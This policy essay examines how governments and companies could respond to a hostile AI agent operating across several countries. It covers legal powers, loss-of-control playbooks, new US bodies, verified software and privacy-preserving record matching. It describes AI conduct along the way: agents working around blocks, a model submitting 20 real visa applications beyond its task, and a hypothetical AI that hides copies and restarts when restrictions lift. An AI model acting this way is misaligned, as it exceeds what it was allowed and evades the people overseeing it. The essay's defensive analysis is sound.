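Even sharing information depends on a law that keeps expiring. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits and other legal risks when they share signs of an attack with each other or the government, as Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) explains. It also protects them when they monitor and defend their own networks. The law lapsed briefly during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026. Congress then extended it until September, and a stopgap budget extended it again until December 11. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*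 (2026) attributes the lack of a longer extension mainly to Senator Rand Paul, who wants to address free speech concerns first.

The House has passed a defense bill that would extend the law through 2035, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed in July. A coalition of 35 business associations asked Congress on November 1 to keep the extension, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). During a lapse, the bank may still share its records with the provider, but its lawyers have good reason to say no, and a hostile agent that follows the news could time its attack for that period.

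### Japan's alternative

Japan has gone further than the United States in writing such powers into one framework. Legislation passed in May 2025 lets the government analyze technical data about internet traffic, such as addresses, but not the content of messages. Police may enter and disable servers used for serious attacks, and the Self-Defense Forces can join in against the most sophisticated ones. An independent commission must approve these operations in advance, but if there is no time, officials may act first and report afterwards. The full system is due to operate by 2027.

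Japan's arrangement would suit the joint team better than the American one, because the same law covers servers at home and abroad, and an exception lets urgent cases proceed without waiting for a meeting. However, Japan's parliament cannot change France's rights, and under the International Law Commission's articles, a state can't use its own law to excuse a breach of international law. Police must consult the foreign minister before disabling a foreign server, and Japan would still need to justify the act by consent, as a countermeasure, or by necessity. Japan said in 2021 that it may invoke necessity.

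### Who can order a system to stop?

If the team could find out which model the agent runs on, it might ask the developer to switch it off, and in Europe a regulator could demand this. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model, or withdraw it from the market. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities have similar powers over risky AI systems and can demand a correction within 15 working days or sooner.

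These are powers to take a product off the market. They work well if the agent reaches its model through the developer's servers, since the developer can then cut it off, but they do much less if the agent runs its own copies. Anybody can download GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face turned to in July, and no order to its developer would delete the downloaded copies. It is also less clear how far the powers extend to a model that a company uses only internally, such as the unreleased one behind most of the agents in the July attack.

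US federal law gives no agency a comparable general power. Under a law against fraud, prosecutors can ask a judge to order quick measures to prevent further losses. The Justice Department used this law in 2014 against GameOver Zeus, a network of infected computers used to steal from bank accounts. It might work in the invented case too, because the agent is stealing from a bank, and an American provider would have to obey the judge. The law would be harder to apply to an agent that had not yet stolen anything.

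California considered a more direct rule in a 2024 bill, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but the governor vetoed it. The state's 2025 law instead requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Officials learn from a report that something is wrong, but the company still decides whether to stop, as OpenAI did when it halted its own tests in July.

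### Delays or safeguards?

All this seems to favor the attacker. The agent can operate across borders without permission or a warrant, and it can look up which countries respond slowly. Agencies may add to the problem by reading the rules more strictly than necessary, as they did before 2001 with the wall between intelligence and criminal investigations. Defenders who must follow the law in four countries will usually start later than an attacker who disregards it.

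But a rule that let American police into French servers would also let every other government's police into American ones. Each government would decide for itself what counts as a hostile agent, and some might define it broadly. The Russian proposals for the UN convention, for example, would put extremism and historical content into the same treaty as computer crime. Requiring permission from a court or a host country also gives somebody outside the joint team one of the few chances to stop an operation. The proposal relies on human direction, and there is little of that if an officer approves 600 freezes out of habit and nobody else has to agree.

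Court review can also become a formality. Between 1979 and 2012, the US court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance rejected 11 of nearly 34,000 requests. But its presiding judge reported in 2013 that about a quarter of the requests over three months had changed substantially because of the court's questions. As with the officer's approvals, the refusal rate is of little use unless somebody also checks what the review changed.

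A request that takes ten months spends most of that time waiting in queues rather than being reviewed, much as the officer's decision took 12 hours mainly because the officer was asleep. Without removing the judge or the host country's consent, governments could save nearly all of that time by putting judges on call at night, using standard forms, and granting permissions that expire unless both sides renew them. The critics are right about the queues, but the delays don't show that defenders would be better off without the reviews.

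Faster procedures help only between governments that want to cooperate. If China refuses, and the danger doesn't meet the legal standard of necessity, the team may have no lawful way to delete the copies there. The bank can still block the transfers, American providers can refuse connections from the Chinese servers, and the supplier can hold the order. The agent would keep running, but it would have to find other victims, perhaps in a country where the banks don't know about it.

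## What plans and bodies exist for an AI emergency?

Once a hostile AI agent has copies in four countries, somebody has to decide who is in charge of the response. In January 2000, the CIA stopped looking for Khalid al-Mihdhar largely because nobody was in charge of his case. Efforts to stop an AI agent could lapse in the same way if a bank, a cloud provider and four governments were all working on it. For each plan or body, it therefore makes sense to ask who is responsible from the first alarm to recovery, and whether they can direct others.

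### Three plans

In 2025, Somani and colleagues at RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, which divides the work into detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation. Governments, AI developers and AI safety institutes would agree beforehand on what counts as a loss of control and on the warning signs, such as an AI system deceiving its operators. A developer who saw those signs would alert the government. The plan relies on these groups coordinating, with each responsible for part of the work.

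*The Loss of Control Playbook*, which Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research wrote the same year, ranks incidents by how severe and lasting they are. The mildest is a "deviation". A "bounded" loss of control causes serious harm, but people could still contain the system. A "strict" loss of control is permanent. Most of the advice concerns the time before an incident. Organizations that deploy AI would limit where they use it, which tools it can reach and what it may do without approval.

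*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) deals more with the emergency itself. It describes containment, "threat neutralization" and recovery, which follow detection and verification. Containment targets the infrastructure an AI system needs to keep running: data centers, networks, robots, factories and electricity. How much of it defenders may shut down depends on the incident's severity and whether the AI is deliberately working against human control.

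| Severity | If the AI is an adversary | If the loss of control is accidental |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: at most one data center | Watch it more closely, isolate particular systems, use other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, limits on speed, human checkpoints |
| Class 1: serious limits on infrastructure | Divide or shut down networks, deny it computing power, respond with other countries | Emergency shutdown orders from regulators, division of national networks |
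| Class 2: widespread shutdown | Cut power and production | Shut systems down in several countries at once |

The measures against accidents are circuit breakers that, like a trading halt, act automatically and are easy to reset, because breaking the connection usually ends a runaway interaction between systems. An adversary would adapt, so officials would deliberately approve each step against it, at a higher level of government each time, and keep the step in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

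Containment alone doesn't remove an adversary. Gruetzemacher describes an AI system that hides pieces of itself on ordinary people's devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when governments appear to be lifting the restrictions. This tactic is a more elaborate version of the six-week pause in the invented case, and it is why neutralization has to come before recovery.

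The table's two columns are harder to tell apart than they look. When OpenAI replaced its hijacked server in July 2026 and resumed testing, it was in effect resetting a circuit breaker, and the agents were soon back on the internet. They worked around whatever blocked them, though they weren't trying to escape human control, so the incident fit partly in each column. In the invented case, the defenders don't know what the laboratory order is for, so they can't be sure of the severity class either.

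Gruetzemacher leaves detection, verification and geopolitics out of the plan, and argues that the response should still work if detection and verification work badly. That may be true of a kill switch in one data center. For a larger response, someone has to judge what kind of incident it is. The plan specifies the level of authority for that decision but doesn't name an official who would stay with the case until recovery.

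### Last resorts

In a study for RAND, Vermeer examined last-resort responses to an AI emergency and concluded that the existing technical options may not be effective. An electromagnetic pulse or a global internet shutdown would do enormous damage to the people it was meant to protect, and specialized AI tools are still speculative. A complete shutdown would also be particularly difficult to achieve. Gruetzemacher replies that a partial shutdown could still disrupt the AI, but expects that the AI would probably keep spreading.

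Cutting off power could affect billions of people by disrupting hospitals and supplies of food and water. Gruetzemacher would therefore reserve Class 2 for an imminent loss of human control over the future, and require extremely high confidence that the threat is real.

Simple arithmetic gives a much lower threshold. Suppose a shutdown would kill 100 million people and has a 50% chance of stopping an AI that would otherwise kill all 8 billion. The shutdown saves lives on average if the threat has more than a 2.5% chance of being real (100 million/(0.5 × 8 billion)). A leader who waited for near certainty would wait far too long. But nobody can reliably tell a 2% threat from a 3% one, and a leader who acted at 2.5% would be responding to a false alarm 39 times out of 40. A hostile agent might also fake the alarm. These numbers are invented, but people are unlikely to get this decision right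 in an afternoon with any realistic numbers, so it's much better to stop the agent while it still occupies one data center.

### Rehearsals

Published exercises have mostly covered smaller problems. In June 2024, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its industry partners held the government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents, with more than 50 specialists. They held a second in September, and in January 2025 CISA published a playbook based on both. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily share information about an attack, but it doesn't put anyone in charge of the response.

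RAND's exercise *Robot Insurgency* is closer to the invented case. Participants played senior US officials during a wave of cyberattacks, and their choices depended heavily on whom they thought they were fighting. That is a problem for a real response, because officials may have to act before they know who is attacking. It took nine days to identify whose agents had attacked Hugging Face.

An exercise also does little good if nobody fixes the problems it finds in time, which was the trouble with Crimson Contagion before COVID-19.

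### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the main new American body, on October 4, 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also lists the vice president and the defense secretary as members. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

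The Super Intelligence Force's job is to coordinate federal policy on AI. It will also consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to advise the government on how to handle AI. The deadline does not limit how long the force will exist.

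The Force has less power than its language suggests. It has told AI companies that it will not tolerate "delayed notification", but Stan reports that it discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Its charter reportedly includes the question of whether companies should have a legal duty to report incidents. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) describes a review of how the government could respond better under its existing authority.

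As Director of National Intelligence, Clayton still can't command other agencies' operations and has no authority over banks or cloud providers. But he can ask the president to give an order, and he has direct access to senior officials. The Force could get agencies to share information, as the White House meetings of December 1999 did, as long as the president and the cabinet stay interested.

The Force may not last long. A president created it, so it can end whenever this president or the next one loses interest. Representative Lori Trahan complained that it had no durable strategy backed by Congress.

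### The first cases

In the Force's first case, Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy didn't load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. In May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

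The Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and it put Michael in charge of designing a reporting system. Anthropic investigated its model, the State Department answered for its website, and the Force made demands about future incidents. That was enough for 20 useless visa applications, but it gives little indication of how a case would be handled if the company didn't know that the agent was its own.

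A week of outages in November grounded flights and hit banks and Microsoft's services, giving the government some unplanned practice for an emergency. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton told a House committee on November 18 that the outages were separate failures linked to maintenance and technical changes, not an attack. Unnamed sources blamed most of them on a rush to repair software flaws with AI.

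In June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) had already provided for a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators would voluntarily coordinate such repairs, from finding flaws to distributing patches. After the outages, the homeland security secretary suggested that companies warn their customers before large updates, but stressed that he was "not pressuring the industry to do it". Clayton could combine reports from many sources and explain them to Congress within days, which is progress on integration, but companies' cooperation was still voluntary.

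### A gap between two definitions

On October 16, the day after the Force's first meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) for organizations that train or test advanced AI agents. It divides ten voluntary practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It advises developers to restrict which agents can communicate with each other, build ways to stop them quickly, run drills, and strengthen containment before restarting anything. It also advises them to open a channel for outsiders to report problems. Such a channel would have helped Hugging Face in July, when it knew that an AI system had attacked it but didn't know whose system it was.

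Among the official documents, this comes closest to a complete plan, and it clearly makes the developer responsible. But each developer sets its own criteria for an incident's severity, because the agencies put off creating common severity scores. A developer can shut down its own agents but can't order a bank to freeze an account.

The advice covers "control incidents", in which agents take significant actions that neither their operator nor an attacker told them to take. Deliberately using an agent to attack a bank is misuse, which is a different body's responsibility.

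Attorney General Todd Blanche set up that body, the Justice Department's own Super Intelligence Task Force, in a memorandum of October 13 that the department made public on November 5. Blanche or two deputies, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, chair it. It coordinates criminal and civil cases against foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters who misuse AI, and deals with the Super Intelligence Force on the department's behalf. ExecutiveGov reports that it took over the staff and open cases of an AI task force announced in January.

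The task force can ask prosecutors to tell it when they open an investigation and before they bring charges. Prosecutors may skip this in an emergency. National Law Review points out that the memorandum doesn't appear to require the task force's approval, but expects the extra step will tend to slow investigations.

In the invented case, nobody knows who built the agent or why. The Justice Department's task force should coordinate the case if somebody sent the agent to steal, while its developer should deal with it if it got loose by itself. Until the defenders find out which happened, neither is clearly responsible, and finding out may take longer than the theft. The FBI could open a case either way, because the bank has lost money. But a prosecutor needs a defendant, and if there isn't one, the criminal case could close while copies of the agent are still running.

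A 2016 presidential directive on serious cyber incidents could cover part of the gap. It sets out the division of work that agencies used after SolarWinds, and it doesn't require them to identify the attacker first. But it has three leaders and covers computer incidents, so it doesn't clearly make anyone responsible for the laboratory order.

### Other governments

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. A warning through it could keep one country from mistaking a runaway agent for an attack by the other. But the channel can't make either side act, and it works only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

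The UK AI Security Institute, a permanent part of the British science and technology department, has many of the specialists a government would want in an emergency. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) notes that the institute had evaluated more than 30 advanced AI systems by the end of 2025. But it isn't a regulator and can't give companies orders. In a British emergency, the department most concerned normally leads, and the Cabinet Office coordinates the others. If an AI agent robbed a bank to pay for laboratory equipment, the lead department could be the Treasury, the Home Office, the health department or the science and technology department. Someone would have to choose among them, preferably before such an emergency.

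The EU AI Office, a permanent part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models and can help the Commission restrict a dangerous one. Under a voluntary code of practice, developers of the most advanced models agree to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious security breach within five. In an emergency, the office would deal with the developer, while the 27 national governments would still be responsible for police, hospitals and power grids.

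### Plans in 24 countries

The World Internet Conference, an organization based in China, compared what 24 countries had in place by August 31, 2026, before Trump created the Force. Researchers checked public documents and sorted each country into one of five tiers on 22 indicators. Counting only the top two tiers, they found:

| Arrangement | Countries in the top two tiers |
|---|---|
| Identifying and monitoring AI risks | 16 of 24 |
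| Responding to incidents, coordinating and learning from them | Around 40% |
| Sharing information and exercising with other countries | 7 of 24 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 of 24 |

To reach the top two tiers for incident response, a country needs an emergency plan that covers AI and a record of using it in an exercise or a real incident. So nine or ten of the countries have a plan and some practice, but fewer may have rehearsed an interagency plan. The seven countries in the third row had all taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario, though not necessarily one about loss of control.

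Governments may also have secret plans that public documents don't reveal, and the researchers acknowledge that failing to find evidence of an arrangement doesn't prove that none exists. But a secret plan is of little help to people who don't know about it, such as the staff of a bank's fraud desk. The pattern also fits the American record, in which agencies have often been better at noticing threats than at acting on them together.

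California's fire services developed the Incident Command System after struggling to work together during fires in 1970. The system sets out who is in charge. A fire normally has one commander, who can direct crews from other agencies under agreements made beforehand and who briefs a successor before handing over. The agencies stay separate, and when several share responsibility, their commanders work from a single plan. The US government made the system its national standard for emergencies in 2004.

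The Force could recommend the same for AI by February, with a named commander for any incident that crosses domains, even if its cause is still unknown. No federal official can simply order a private company to help, so the bank, the cloud provider and the laboratory supplier would have to sign their agreements before the emergency.

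## Can defenses be built so that slow institutions suffice?

Signing agreements before an emergency saves time during it, and defenders can prepare much else in advance. If the bank's software has no flaw for the hostile agent to use, it matters less that the joint team needs a day to convene. Drexler's four preparatory steps rest on this idea, which is probably the best reply to the claim that people are too slow. Institutions would make most of their slow decisions years before the attack. They could remove flaws from software, control the resources an agent needs, and compare records across agencies without pooling them.

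### Software with a proof

The most thorough way to harden software is formal verification. Engineers write a specification of exactly what a program should do, then prove mathematically that the code meets it. A computer checks every step of the proof. The proof covers every possible input, including those nobody has tested.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel of about 10,000 lines of code. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart and controls what each may use. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the original work at about 20 person-years and more than 100,000 lines of proof. The developers completed the main proof in 2009, and the seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since. In some configurations, further proofs show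 that one program can't change another's data, block its resources or read its secrets without permission. If the hostile agent took over a web browser on such a machine, it couldn't get from there into the payment software, as long as the designers had set the permissions correctly.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs leave out. They don't cover about 340 lines of low-level processor instructions or 1,200 lines of start-up code. They also assume that the hardware works and that devices with direct access to memory behave. The secrecy proof excludes timing channels, through which one program can infer another's secrets from how long operations take. These gaps matter, because developers have found small errors in every kind of unverified code in the kernel.

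A proof also covers only the properties in its specification. If the agent has a customer's password, verified payment software will follow its specification and make the fraudulent payment. Even a computer built entirely from verified parts can behave incorrectly as a whole. Anjana Rajan, a former White House cybersecurity official, raised this problem in a keynote abstract published by seL4 (2026).

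AI is reducing the work needed to write proofs. One research team trained small language models to suggest the next step of a proof, and used other software to repair faulty steps and discard dead ends. Their system proved up to 77.6% of the test theorems from the seL4 operating system kernel, though its success rate fell as proofs got longer. In an earlier study, GPT-4 proved 20% of an easier set. Experts who worked with the new system wrote 71% less of the proofs themselves.

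About 60% of the errors in the rejected steps were references to facts that didn't exist. They wasted much of the system's work, but none could get into a finished proof because the proof checker rejected them. Proof-writing is therefore close to an ideal bounded task, because people need to read the theorem but can leave the proof to machines. However, people had already written all the theorems in this test. For a bank, somebody would have to decide what its software must never do.

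### Repairing flaws before attackers use them

Most software will probably never have such a proof, so defenders also use AI to find and repair ordinary flaws. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for automated systems that do this. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the organizers had planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. The systems found 54 and patched 43, taking 45 minutes per patch on average, at about $152 per successful task. (DARPA elsewhere gives success rates of 86% and 68% instead of 77% and 61%. The same counts produce the higher rates if only 63 flaws are included.)

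The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reports that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C, the language of most operating systems.

At a 61% repair rate, an attacker would often still have a flaw to exploit. If the bank's network contains five flaws and AI has an independent 61% chance of repairing each, it repairs all five only 8% of the time. The agent would have to find a remaining flaw, and might then run into other defenses.

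By 2026, AI was finding flaws faster than people could deal with them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks, and that progress now depends on how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch them. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), software maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them, or 6%. That share will probably rise, because many of the reports were recent. But rushing causes problems too, as the outages of November 2026 may show.

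Old systems are harder still. Health care organizations take an average of 491 days to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to an official at ARPA-H, a US health research agency, cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. One alternative to repairing old software is to isolate it. The engineering company DornerWorks is developing a way to run a satellite's complete old program inside a sealed compartment on seL4, and then move its functions out one at a time. That would limit the damage from unrepaired flaws, but someone would still have to fund and install it.

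Hardening mainly reduces the need for speed, because a flaw that engineers repaired in March requires no emergency decision in July. It still requires persistence, since programs change and every change needs another check. It does little to reduce the need for integration, because an agent that can't break into a bank can still open an account there under a false name and order from a supplier.

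### Controlling what an agent needs

Defenders can also make an agent's supplies harder to get, even if they don't know what it is planning. Every agent needs computers, and the hypothetical one also needs money and false names.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare advanced AI chips to uranium. They want governments to know where the chips are, stop smuggling, and use chips that can reveal their location. They regard adding the location feature as a "tame" technical problem. Enforcing export controls, reporting suspicious shipments to allies and checking customers' identities are "wicked" problems, which have no final solution and require continual adjustment. So the plan needs institutions that keep working on these problems, even though the technical part may be fairly easy.

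| Resource | Who controls access | What they can do beforehand | How an agent might get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large computing capacity | Chip makers, governments that license exports, cloud providers | Track chips and check who rents many of them | Hack other people's computers or run a smaller model |
| Payment | Banks, card networks, cryptocurrency exchanges | Check customers and delay unusual transfers | Use honest customers' accounts or pay people to move money |
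| Verified identity | Governments, company registries, firms that check documents | Tie each account to a real person or company | Steal an identity or hire somebody to lend one |

These checks often raise the price of an attack without preventing it. Suppose false identities cost $50 each and the cloud provider detects 90% of them. The agent then needs an average of ten identities per account, so its forty accounts cost $20,000 instead of $2,000. That would deter many petty criminals, but an agent with enough stolen money could pay it.

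Control of computing capacity works best against someone who wants to train a powerful new model or run thousands of copies of one. It works much less well against an agent that uses a downloaded model on hacked office computers, because nobody sells it a chip or rents it a server. Small models can also do useful specialized work. For example, He and colleagues chose small models, with sizes such as 7 billion parameters, to suggest proof steps, and a model of that size can run on a good gaming computer. Still, most office computers can't run the best models, so an agent that has to rely on those computers will probably be slower or less capable.

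The company or agency that controls a resource also has to know that something is wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI controlled all the computers its agents ran on, but it didn't stop them while it was unaware of the attack.

These controls reduce the need for speed, because nobody has to freeze an account that the agent never opened. They also make persistence easier for institutions. A bank checks new customers every day, so the agent gains little by waiting six weeks. Institutions still need integration, because the cloud provider, the bank and the supplier each control a different resource. If one supplier refuses an order, the agent may succeed with a less careful competitor that hasn't heard about the refusal.

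### Comparing records without pooling them

Privacy law, official secrecy and commercial interests often prevent organizations from sharing that kind of information. In *Security without Dystopia*, another essay in the *AI Prospects* series, Drexler proposes "structured transparency", which means specifying exactly what information leaves a set of records, who receives it and under what conditions. A system might remove names, limit the number and kinds of questions, or require several officials to approve access. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar when they let each other inspect their missile sites but restricted how often inspectors came and what they could see.

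Suppose a police fraud unit has the names of two companies that received stolen money. An agency that monitors laboratory supplies has the names of two companies whose orders suppliers refused. The agencies want to find out whether any name is on both lists without revealing the other names.

The agencies first turn the names into numbers using the same public rule. Each agency then chooses a secret operation. The fraud unit squares the numbers, and the laboratory agency cubes them.

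| Step | Fraud unit's list | Laboratory agency's list |
|---|---|---|
| Turn names into numbers | 5 and 7 | 7 and 4 |
| Apply the owner's secret and send the result | 25 and 49 | 343 and 64 |
| Apply the other agency's secret and return the result | 15,625 and 117,649 | 117,649 and 4,096 |

The number 117,649 appears in both lists, because squaring and then cubing a number gives the same result as cubing and then squaring it. If the agencies keep the numbers in order, each can see which of its own names matched. Each also learns how many names the other has, but they can hide the true number by adding invented names.

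Anyone can undo a square, so this version would protect nothing. In practice, agencies would use a method called private set intersection. One common form raises each number to a secret power and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a number hundreds of digits long. Nobody knows how to reverse that in a reasonable time with ordinary computers.

In the invented case, the match would be the shell company. The method finds only exact matches, though, and a misspelling like the one in the Abdulmutallab case would turn the name into a completely different number. Agencies could add likely misspellings, but that would produce more false matches.

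A dishonest agency could also submit every name in a telephone book and learn the other agency's whole list. Drexler's limit on questions would help, because checking a million people at 500 names a month would take about 167 years.

Comparing names can't reveal a connection between records that share no name, such as thefts whose total matches the price of a laboratory order. To find such connections, Drexler proposes a more ambitious design in which AI systems would read detailed records inside a secure computer, follow any clue and report only specific signs of a threat. Investigators could then ask a limited number of questions about the case, and strong evidence would give them access to more information, much as a subpoena does.

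That computer would be an obvious target for a hostile agent. A verified kernel could help protect it, but timing channels might still leak secrets. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, proofs that rule out such leaks are a work in progress.

It could also become a tool for surveillance. Whoever defines the signs of a threat could include attendance at a protest, and a government that controls the limits on questions could raise them. Drexler wants overseers who can withdraw access, and encryption keys divided among several people, but these safeguards help only if the overseers and key holders are independent of the government. He also lists complexity, reliability and trust as unsolved challenges. Comparing short lists of suspect companies seems well worth trying, but the larger system would need much stronger safeguards before anyone gave it a whole country's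 records.

Structured transparency mainly makes integration easier. With a routine comparison, nobody has to suspect beforehand that the bank's and the supplier's records belong together. But a match is only a lead, and someone still has to treat it as urgent, which the FBI failed to do with Khalid al-Mihdhar in August 2001.

### Preparation needs persistence too

In a 2025 paper for Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, Generous and colleagues argue that existing US defense programs can't preserve security by themselves. Planners designed these programs before capable AI, on assumptions about how fast science would advance. For example, at the rate predictions of the most complex protein structures improved between 1994 and 2016, they would not have reached the accuracy AI has already achieved until the 2070s. Meanwhile, even modest changes to nuclear warheads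 typically take a decade.

The paper calls for dedicated teams and resources to be in place before a malicious AI escapes human control, and for an isolated computer for studying rogue AI. It also calls for more secrecy, because developers train AI on the same methods that defenders use to detect malicious behavior. It compares this training to giving an adversary "our war plans". This is a good argument about detection rules, but it applies much less to verified software. Anyone can read seL4's code and proofs, and the proofs remain valid after an attacker has read them.

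The paper is more convincing about the weakness of existing programs than about what should replace them. It recommends a large new AI facility for laboratories like the one that funded the paper, and it admits it has no satisfactory answer to AI that lets small groups create serious threats.

It also points out that governments have long been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never appear. This is a serious problem for the whole approach, because preparation is meant to spare institutions from reacting quickly, but they must keep funding it through quiet years. Pandemic preparedness shows how easily that funding lapses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre began looking at seL4 in 2016 and was still working on its use ten years later, which is encouraging evidence of persistence but also shows how long adoption takes.

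A law can make preparation depend less on annual budgets. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, sets security requirements that manufacturers must meet to sell digital products. June Andronick of the seL4 Foundation reports that the people drafting the Act's standard for operating systems have accepted three proposals to include formal verification, though the standard isn't final. Legislators would still have to resist pressure to weaken the law, and regulators would have to enforce it.

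Some preparations also survive neglect better than others. A proof stays valid as long as the code and hardware don't change, even if everyone forgets about it, whereas a list comparison becomes useless once people stop reading the matches. An institution that doubts it will last should therefore probably pay for verified software first, while it still has the money and political support.
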